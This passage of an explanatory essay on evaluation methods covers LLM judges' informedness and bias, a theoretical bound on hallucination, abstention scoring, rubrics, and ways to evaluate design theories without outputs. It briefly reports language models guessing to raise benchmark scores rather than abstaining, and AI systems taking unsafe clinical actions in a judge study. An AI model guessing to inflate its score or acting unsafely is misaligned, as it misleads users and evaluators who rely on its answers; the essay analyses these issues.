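| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's informedness was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. Only PPI++ clearly got the direction of the difference right, and its estimate was three times too large. This is an extreme case, and the judge did better on mathematics, but computing informedness separately for each model would have shown in advance that the comparison could not be trusted.

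The same problem can arise when one study compares several prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and used an automatic scorer to flag answers that made unsupported claims. The scorer had an F1 of 0.916 over 288 answers. Its false positive rate was 1 in 38 under one prompt and 7 in 21 under another, though chance could explain the spread with so few cases.

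A second check, on 300 matched cases, is stronger evidence. The scorer's labels showed a 9.3-point rise in unsupported claims when the prompt expressed certainty, compared with a neutral prompt. The reference labels showed a rise of 2.3 points, and the true rise could easily be zero. Another language model produced the reference labels, so the check shows that two automatic graders disagree but not which is right.

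### Choosing a judge

A true gap between two systems appears in the pass rates multiplied by the judge's informedness. For this reason *Balanced Accuracy*, by researchers at Meta, recommends choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy. In its first example, two judges look for policy violations in 1,000 outputs, 83 of which contain one:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
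| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Informedness | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge 2 has higher F1 and accuracy. But a true 10-point gap between two generators would appear as about 6 points with judge 1 and 5 with judge 2, so the Meta researchers prefer judge 1.

Their argument leaves out the random variation added by false alarms, and judge 1 wrongly flags 15% of harmless outputs. To have an 80% chance of telling a generator with 3% violations from one with 1%, an evaluator would need about 13,800 outputs from each generator with judge 1 and about 12,700 with judge 2. To tell 30% from 20%, the evaluator would need about 870 with judge 1 and 1,030 with judge 2. Judge 1 is therefore better when violations are common and slightly worse when they are rare.

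The researchers also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the systems best in 75% of the simulations, and F1 did in 62%. But the researchers drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing and would not be shortlisted in practice. The recommendation is a sound default for comparing systems if the judge's error rates are the same for each system, which the paper lists as an assumption.

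Many evaluators instead report how often a judge agrees with people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human preferences on 85% of pairs in MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers. Its kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues treat the gap between the two figures as a sign of how far raw agreement overstates a judge's ability, but part of it probably arises because their raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called a tie. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

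In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong. A judge's success on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another. Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when asked again, but it chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time. Repeating a test can show that a judge is consistent without revealing that it is biased.

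Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that predictions assuming independence typically missed a jury's real accuracy by 8 or 9 points, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three LLM judges did not beat the best single judge, although the researchers picked that judge on the same data, which favours the single judge in the comparison.

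A judge that is good enough to compare systems may still be poor at finding individual bad outputs. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in records of AI systems doing clinical work. Only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of actions were unsafe, and 63% would be correct if 5% were, which again follows from Bayes' rule. The false alarms matter to a hospital that wants to stop unsafe actions, but a researcher can correct for them when estimating how common unsafe actions are.

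### Marking errors in hotel summaries

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tested LLM judges on short highlights that language models had written from longer hotel descriptions. The judges had to mark the exact words that were wrong and name the type of error, which is harder than deciding pass or fail. Two groups of human annotators marked the same texts, so the researchers could score one group against the other, then score each LLM judge in the same way.

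The table gives F1 against the first human group. A strict match requires overlapping words and the same error type, while a loose match requires only overlapping words.

| | Longer descriptions, strict | Longer, loose | Shorter descriptions, strict | Shorter, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human group | 0.199 | 0.340 | 0.106 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o | 0.092 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.270 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.069 | 0.157 | 0.074 | 0.197 |

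Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no model reached the agreement between the two human groups. Their figures support this for the longer descriptions, but on the shorter ones GPT-4o's strict F1 was higher than the human score. This was partly because GPT-4o had higher recall after marking 298 errors, compared with 144 and 161 for the human groups.

The human annotations were also unreliable. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, which Gemma 3 and another model, o3-mini, both passed. Experts at the hotel-search company trivago found no error in slightly over half of a sample of the marked passages. The models failed to match these annotators, but whether a model matches them is only weak evidence of its quality.

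### A lower bound on a generator's errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, a model that often fails to tell valid statements from errors must also generate errors.

They assume a finite set of plausible texts, V of them valid and E of them errors, and training data that contain only valid ones. Next they define a classification test. Half of its cases are valid texts, drawn with the same probabilities as the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The classifier is the language model itself, which counts as calling a text valid if its probability of producing that text is above 1/E. The theorem is

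generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof treats the two kinds of classification error separately. Every error that the classifier wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/E, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model must generate errors at least a tenth of the time. If the classifier wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 20% of the training distribution, the model puts 20% of its own probability, give or take δ, on texts below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold can hold at most V/E of the model's total probability, because each has at most 1/E, and the rest of the probability below the threshold must fall on errors. Valid texts and errors each make up half of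 the test, so adding the error rates for the two halves gives twice the overall classification error rate.

For questions, V and E are the numbers of valid answers and errors for each question. Suppose a model knows the right answer to 80% of questions about people's birthdays and guesses evenly among 365 dates for the rest. Each question has one valid answer and 364 errors. When the model guesses, it gives the right date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects it. The classification error rate is 10%, δ is zero, and the bound is 0.20 − 1/364, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

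The bound depends on δ being small. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. If the training data never contain that answer, δ is 1 and the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem places no limit on this model. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small, because otherwise scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the predictions. Later training need not keep δ small, so the theorem constrains base models, which have had only pretraining. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) expect models to be poorly calibrated in this sense after further training. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that errors of this kind are avoidable because models can decline to answer.

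A bound of this sort gives a theoretical floor, not a measurement of any system, and the true error rate may be far higher. Its terms depend on the full set of plausible errors, which nobody can list outside simple cases like birthdays. An evaluator also can't put an LLM judge's error rate into it, because the theorem's classifier uses the generator's own probabilities. If a judge mislabels 14% of the council summaries, it doesn't follow that the summariser errs at least 28% of the time. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work as "entirely theoretical".

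Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's pass rate but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, the same ratio used in net benefit, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t.

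In a test of a simple safeguard, four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered their accuracy. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved their scores at every penalty for wrong answers. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the safeguard scored less than the zero they would have got by never answering.

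### Rubrics, preferences and real tasks

Pass or fail is sometimes too crude, as when two summaries are both accurate but one is much clearer. An alternative is a rubric, which lists criteria and assigns points to each. A rubric for the council summary might give 5 points for reporting the library decision, 2 for the vote, 1 for the date of the next meeting and 2 for being easy to follow. A summary that meets only the first two criteria gets 7 points, and one that meets only the last three gets 5. If every criterion counted equally, the second summary would score higher. The score therefore depends on somebody's view of what residents need, though readers can inspect the weights.

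A rubric also splits one judgement into several, each of which can be wrong. On HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions by rubric, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 92 wrong verdicts by one judging model. Three LLM judges repeated 55.8% of them, about twice the baseline of 27.5%, so agreement among judges that a criterion was met is limited evidence that it was.

Another method is to show people two outputs and ask which they prefer. This needs no definition of a good summary, and it is sensitive to small differences. The resulting win rate depends on the competing system, the prompts and the people judging. If a summariser wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate is 0.50 to 0.69. Both summarisers may still have misreported the source.

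When an LLM judge replaces the voters, the order of the two outputs matters too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the order changed the verdict on 32% of pairs for the weakest judge, and on 12% to 15% for some of the strongest. Evaluators can show each pair in both orders. They can also correct the win rate with the formula for pass rates, counting a pair as positive if people prefer the system under evaluation. Lee and colleagues applied this correction to six older chatbots, using human votes on a tenth of the pairs, and removed most of the bias. The intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar chatbots.

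The most direct evidence comes from people using the output for a task. An evaluator could give residents one of two summaries, ask them whether the library will close, and record how many answer correctly and how long they take. A summary that readers like but misunderstand would do badly on this test. Such trials are slow and expensive, and their results depend on whether the tasks and participants resemble the real ones.

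Larsen and colleagues give the outputs of two generative AI systems as an example of outputs that may not be directly comparable, so a comparison of such systems concerns their characteristics and bears on characteristic validity. Rubric scores and preferences fit this description, since someone has to decide that a summary is clear or that one is better than another. The residents' test fits it less well, because correct answers and reading times are comparable results. Larsen and colleagues class a similar timed trial, of a search tool for aircraft maintenance staff, as evidence of efficacy. An evaluator who can turn a vague claim of quality into a task with a checkable result can therefore do without a judge of the text, but needs a good argument that the task is the one that matters.

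## Theories, design principles and other contributions without outputs

Council summaries and protein designs are hard to score, but an evaluator can read or test them. Some researchers contribute only advice on how to build a system, which leaves no outputs to count. Larsen and colleagues say, in a single sentence, that precision, recall and F1 do not apply to design theories.

A design theory explains how to build systems of a certain kind and why they should work. Gregor and Jones (2007), in *The Anatomy of a Design Theory*, divide it into eight components. The table lists these components for a made-up example, the conversation theory, which concerns filters like filter A.

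| Component | In the conversation theory |
|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Fewer moderation errors on public text chat |
| Constructs | Message, conversation, harm |
| Principles of form and function | The filter judges each message together with the messages before it |
| Artifact mutability | How such filters can change as slang changes |
| Testable propositions | Filters built this way make fewer errors than filters that read single messages |
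| Justificatory knowledge | Linguistic research on how the meaning of a remark depends on what came before |
| Principles of implementation | Advice on storing and labelling whole conversations |
| Expository instantiation | One example filter |

Seven of the eight components are statements. They flag no messages, so TP, FP and FN are all zero, and F1 is 0/0, which is undefined rather than low. This argument relies on the distinction Larsen and colleagues draw between working systems, whose effects people can measure, and blueprints, which yield nothing until someone builds or interprets them. The eighth component is a working filter, which an evaluator can score in the usual way.

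The argument applies to more than theories. March and Smith (1995) sorted artifacts into constructs (the vocabulary of a field), models, methods and instantiations (working systems). Of these, only instantiations have outputs of their own. *Positioning and Presenting Design Science Research for Maximum Impact* (Gregor and Hevner, 2013) arranges contributions on three levels, from a single working system, through methods and principles, to a well-developed design theory.

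One paper can contribute on several levels. Gregor and Hevner's example is a 1993 paper by Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami on finding patterns in sales records. It contributed a general method, a new concept called the "confidence" of a rule, and software that the researchers ran on a supermarket's database. The confidence of the rule that people who buy bread also buy butter is the share of baskets with bread that also contain butter. This is the precision of a classifier that predicts butter whenever a basket contains bread. Precision can therefore be calculated for the rule, but not for the concept of confidence, which makes no predictions.

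### Scoring a system built from the theory

Researchers could test the conversation theory by building a filter from it and scoring the filter. Gregor and Jones would mostly agree, since they expected researchers to test a design theory's propositions by building a system or, in rare cases, by deduction. Larsen and colleagues accept that a built system can provide evidence but deny that a theory always needs one.

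The score measures only the filter, and many different filters fit the theory. Lukyanenko and Parsons (2020), in *Design Theory Indeterminacy*, discuss a theory for websites where volunteers report wildlife. According to the theory, designers should let volunteers describe the features of what they saw instead of picking a species from a list. A designer could do this with a set of features to tick, an empty text box, or a text box that suggests words as the volunteer types, and the theory doesn't specify which.

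A working system also needs parts that the theory does not cover. For example, volunteers might leave the wildlife site because they distrust the scientists on its "About Us" page. The theory usually does not cover a filter's threshold, so a team that followed the conversation theory faithfully but chose a bad threshold could easily score lower than a team that did not know the theory.

This can reverse a conclusion, as a hotel in Germany found. Tiefenbeck and colleagues wanted to test the principle that direct feedback on energy use makes people use less. They fitted shower meters in 40 rooms for six months, with four versions of the display:

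| Display | Energy use |
|---|---|
| Water temperature only | Baseline for comparison |
| Temperature and litres used | Lower |
| Temperature, litres and an energy rating from A to G | Lower |
| All of these, plus a polar bear on a shrinking ice floe | Apparently higher, by 6.8% |

The researchers had expected the polar bear to work best. Building only that version would have given them evidence against the principle, while building only the second would have given them evidence for it. The 6.8% figure is a tentative result from one hotel, but its size doesn't affect the point that the same principle gave different results in different displays.

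Lukyanenko and Parsons treat added features as a threat to instantiation validity. In *Artifact Sampling*, Lukyanenko, Samuel and Parsons (2018) define this as how well observations of a system's features justify conclusions about the constructs or principles the system is supposed to embody. They divide it into inner validity (how faithfully the system embodies the principle) and outer validity (whether the conclusions follow from all the evidence).

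A filter built from the conversation theory could fail on either count. Its developers might intend it to read the last twenty messages, but a bug could cut off all but the newest. Its F1 would then be irrelevant to the theory, because the filter never read a conversation. Or the filter might read conversations properly and improve on its predecessor only because the developers had switched to a larger model to handle the longer text.

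A single F1 score isn't enough to detect either problem. An ablation study comes closer to detecting them because it holds the model constant, comparing the same filter with and without the earlier messages, but it still covers only one filter.

### Several systems from one theory

How much one filter's result counts for or against a theory depends on how strong the theory's claim is. One success is enough to support the claim that a filter that reads conversations can reach an F1 of 0.80, and one clear failure is enough to refute the claim that reading conversations improves every filter. Most design theories claim something in between, that following the principle usually helps. Lukyanenko and Parsons therefore describe causes in design theories as probabilistic. Repeated successes and failures across different systems are evidence about such claims, and this is the best answer to the view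 that scores have no bearing on theories.

Lukyanenko and colleagues propose collecting such evidence deliberately. Researchers would list the ways a system could embody the principle, choose several that differ, and test each one separately. The idea comes from psychology, where Egon Brunswik complained in the 1940s that experimenters carefully sampled people but not the objects they showed them. As a starting point, Lukyanenko and colleagues tentatively suggest testing three to seven systems, based on a rule from questionnaire design.

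Suppose six teams each build a filter and measure how much its F1 rises when it reads the conversation. Here are two made-up sets of results:

| Filter | Messages of history | Gain in F1, consistent case | Gain in F1, mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| 2 | 50 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 5 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 50 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 5 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| 6 | 50 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
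| Average | | +0.03 | +0.03 |

The average gain is the same in both cases, but it is about eight standard errors above zero in the consistent case and only about one and a half in the mixed case. The sample size for the theory is six filters, however many messages each team used. Testing on a million messages instead of 10,000 would make each gain more precise, but would do little to show whether a seventh filter would also improve.

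All three filters with a short history improved a lot, while the three with a long history barely improved or got worse, so perhaps the theory should include advice to keep the history short. The teams would have noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so they would need to test it on new filters.

Six filters are not a random sample of possible filters, because there is no list to draw from. If one laboratory built all six, they probably reflect its habits. A better test would have outside developers build filters from their own reading of the written theory, since it is supposed to guide people who did not help write it.

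Defenders of a theory can also blame every failure on the implementation. That is reasonable when one implementation fails. But if six competent teams fail for six unrelated reasons, the theory is either wrong or too hard to apply, and being too hard to apply is nearly as bad for a theory meant to guide builders.

Some abstract contributions leave far fewer choices to the people who implement them. When a method is an exact algorithm, two correct implementations should give the same output on the same data, so one program's score is good evidence of how the algorithm performs on similar data.

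### Agreement without truth

A taxonomy seems to escape the argument, because people can use it to label cases. Suppose a researcher proposes a taxonomy of back pain, and two doctors use it to sort the same 1,000 patients. For the category "nerve-related", their answers give this table:

| | Doctor 2: nerve-related | Doctor 2: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: nerve-related | 80 | 40 | 120 |
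| Doctor 1: other | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A table comparing two doctors' labels looks like a confusion matrix, and the same formulas can be applied to it. With doctor 2 as the reference, doctor 1 has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80. With doctor 1 as the reference, these values swap. F1 is 0.73 either way, because its formula treats false positives and false negatives alike. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0.69.

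Filter A's reference labels also came from people, but that was not a problem because the claim was about the filter, and the chat service had accepted the annotators as its standard. Here the claim is about the taxonomy, but the table compares the answers of two doctors who both used it, and neither doctor's answers are the truth about nerves.

The table shows whether two people can apply the categories consistently, which matters because a taxonomy that doctors apply differently is of little use for treatment or research. But consistent use doesn't show that a taxonomy is true. Two people sorting patients by star sign from their dates of birth would have an F1 of 1.00, even though star signs explain nothing about back problems.

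Larsen and colleagues met this limit when they tested their own framework of claims and validities. Two of them independently sorted the 70 definitions from their review into its categories and agreed on 79.2% (kappa 0.73). In an earlier step, two of them decided which validity types concerned artifacts at all and agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.79). These respectable figures support the claim that people who know the framework well can apply it. They are weaker evidence that other people can, because the sorters had designed the categories. They are not evidence that these categories are better than Kroop's five, which another pair of designers might apply just as consistently.

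### Theories that predict, and what a prescription leaves open

A later outcome can supply the missing standard. If the back pain taxonomy predicts which patients will recover without surgery, researchers can wait a year and compare the predictions with what happened.

Some theories make such predictions directly. One example is the theory that a software project will miss its deadline if the customer changes the requirements after coding begins. It assigns a label to every project, so a researcher could apply it to 200 finished projects, fill in a confusion matrix and report an F1 for the theory. The researcher would have to decide what counts as a change, but would not need to build anything. These measures can therefore apply to abstract theories, which makes Larsen and colleagues' example of a design theory a better choice than a general statement about theories.

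Could a design theory be scored the same way, by counting systems instead of messages? Lukyanenko and Parsons say its advice typically takes the form "If you want to achieve Y, do X". Suppose researchers examine 50 wildlife websites, 20 of which follow the theory, and treat the theory as predicting success for those 20 and failure for the other 30.

| | Attracted enough volunteers | Did not | Total |
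|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the theory | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Did not follow it | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. The 10 successful sites that did not follow the theory count as false negatives, which lowers recall and therefore F1. They should not count against the theory, because advice to do X does not imply that X is the only way to succeed.

The useful comparison is between the success rates, 75% for sites that followed the theory and 33% for sites that didn't. This gap could still be misleading, because teams that read design research may also have more money. Randomly assigning which teams get the advice would remove that problem.

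### Proof

Mathematical proofs are also abstract, and checking their reasoning is a much better way to evaluate them than any score. Piramuthu and Doss (2017), one of the examples in Larsen and colleagues' paper, designed a protocol for checking the identity of several radio tags at once and formally proved that it met the strongest security requirement in an existing framework.

A reader checks a proof step by step, and one invalid step in 50 is enough to leave the conclusion unsupported, so the percentage of valid steps doesn't measure whether the proof succeeds.

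Testing could not have replaced the proof. If a million random attempts to forge a tag's identity all failed, the true success rate of random attempts would probably be below three in a million. But an attacker would look for the one method that works instead of trying at random. A proof covers every attack that its assumptions allow, including attacks nobody has thought of.

A proof about a protocol is limited by its assumptions. It does not show that a manufacturer programmed the tags correctly, or that an attacker can't learn the secret key by some means the mathematics leaves out. It also doesn't show that the protocol is fast enough to be useful in a warehouse.

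A few design theories also rest on proof. *Positioning the Normalized Systems Theory in a Design Theory* describes rules for designing software, with a proof that systems that follow them remain stable under anticipated changes. The restriction to anticipated changes matters because unexpected ones may harm a business most. Finding out whether a firm's real changes resemble the anticipated ones takes observation.

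### Focus groups and expert review

Most design theories come with neither a proof nor six independent systems, so researchers usually evaluate them by asking people. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023) used focus groups to assess principles for shared knowledge platforms, and claimed that the principles were accessible, important, novel and insightful, effective, and specific enough to act on.

A focus group is good evidence for some of these qualities and poor evidence for others. If members of the intended audience read a principle and can't explain what they would do with it, it isn't accessible to them, which an F1 score would not have shown. Judging novelty requires people who know the earlier work. A focus group can only predict effectiveness, and even the shower researchers, who were experts on their subject, made a wrong prediction about their own display.

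Valecha and colleagues (2013) proposed a shared vocabulary for messages between emergency services and claimed that it was complete and correct. They presented it to focus groups of emergency response experts. An experienced firefighter may notice that it has no term for a road blocked by flooding, and one such gap disproves completeness. If nobody notices a gap, completeness becomes more plausible, but people are bad at noticing what is missing from a list.

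A count would help to assess this claim. Someone could check how many of 500 real messages the vocabulary can express. If it could express 460, its coverage, a measure much like recall, would be 0.92. But the sample would include few, if any, of the rarest emergencies, where a missing word might do the most harm.

Larsen and colleagues also relied on expert opinion to evaluate their framework. They invited 11 design scientists, with an average of 13 years' experience since their doctorates, to an hour-long online presentation and asked them to apply the framework to their own projects. On a seven-point scale, the participants rated its usefulness at 5.64 and their intention to use it at 6.15, and all of them said they intended to use it.

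This shows that experienced researchers could follow the framework and liked it, but not that papers written with it make better-supported claims. To test that, someone would have to assign authors to write with or without the framework, then have readers judge the papers without knowing which ones used it.

They also ran something close to an ablation study without any outputs. An early version of the framework had another category, for comparisons with users' requirements. Two of the researchers re-sorted the two definitions and seven evaluations they had put in it, and all nine fit into the remaining categories, so they dropped the category. The logic is sound, but they already doubted that the category was necessary and did the re-sorting together, so an independent sorter might have found some of the nine harder to place.

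### Is such evidence easier to pass?

A sceptic could say that researchers who ask friendly colleagues for an opinion will nearly always get the answer they want, while a classifier can do badly on a test set. This is partly right, because researchers rarely say before a focus group what result would count as failure, and people who accept an invitation to discuss a proposal may be kinder to it than people who have to use it.

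Kroop cites a review by De Sordi and colleagues (2020) of 152 articles, which judged 86% of artifact evaluations in design science unrealistic, meaning that their criteria were not practical in real situations. The figure covers artifacts in general, so it doesn't show that evaluations of theories are worse than evaluations of software. Kroop also treats technical reliability as less relevant to purely theoretical work, but still requires valid instruments. A questionnaire about "usefulness" therefore needs justification as much as a set of reference labels does.

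Numerical tests can be easy to pass too. A rule that flags everything has perfect recall, and tuning a classifier's threshold on the test set can inflate its scores. Expert opinion can also lead researchers to change a proposal. At the first workshop on Larsen and colleagues' framework, some of the 15 participants found it complex, and the researchers simplified it.

The strength of evidence depends on the claim. A trial in which ten practitioners try to use a set of principles is better evidence than any F1 that practitioners can understand them. But if the claim is that systems built from the principles work better, results from several such systems are much stronger evidence than those practitioners' opinions.

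Researchers can make a focus group a stricter test with little extra effort. They can show participants an older set of principles next to the new one without saying which is theirs. This also provides the comparison that Larsen and colleagues consider part of every validation. They can ask participants to sketch a system from the principles before asking for their opinion, and can let someone else choose the participants. They can also write down beforehand which answers would make them change or abandon the proposal.
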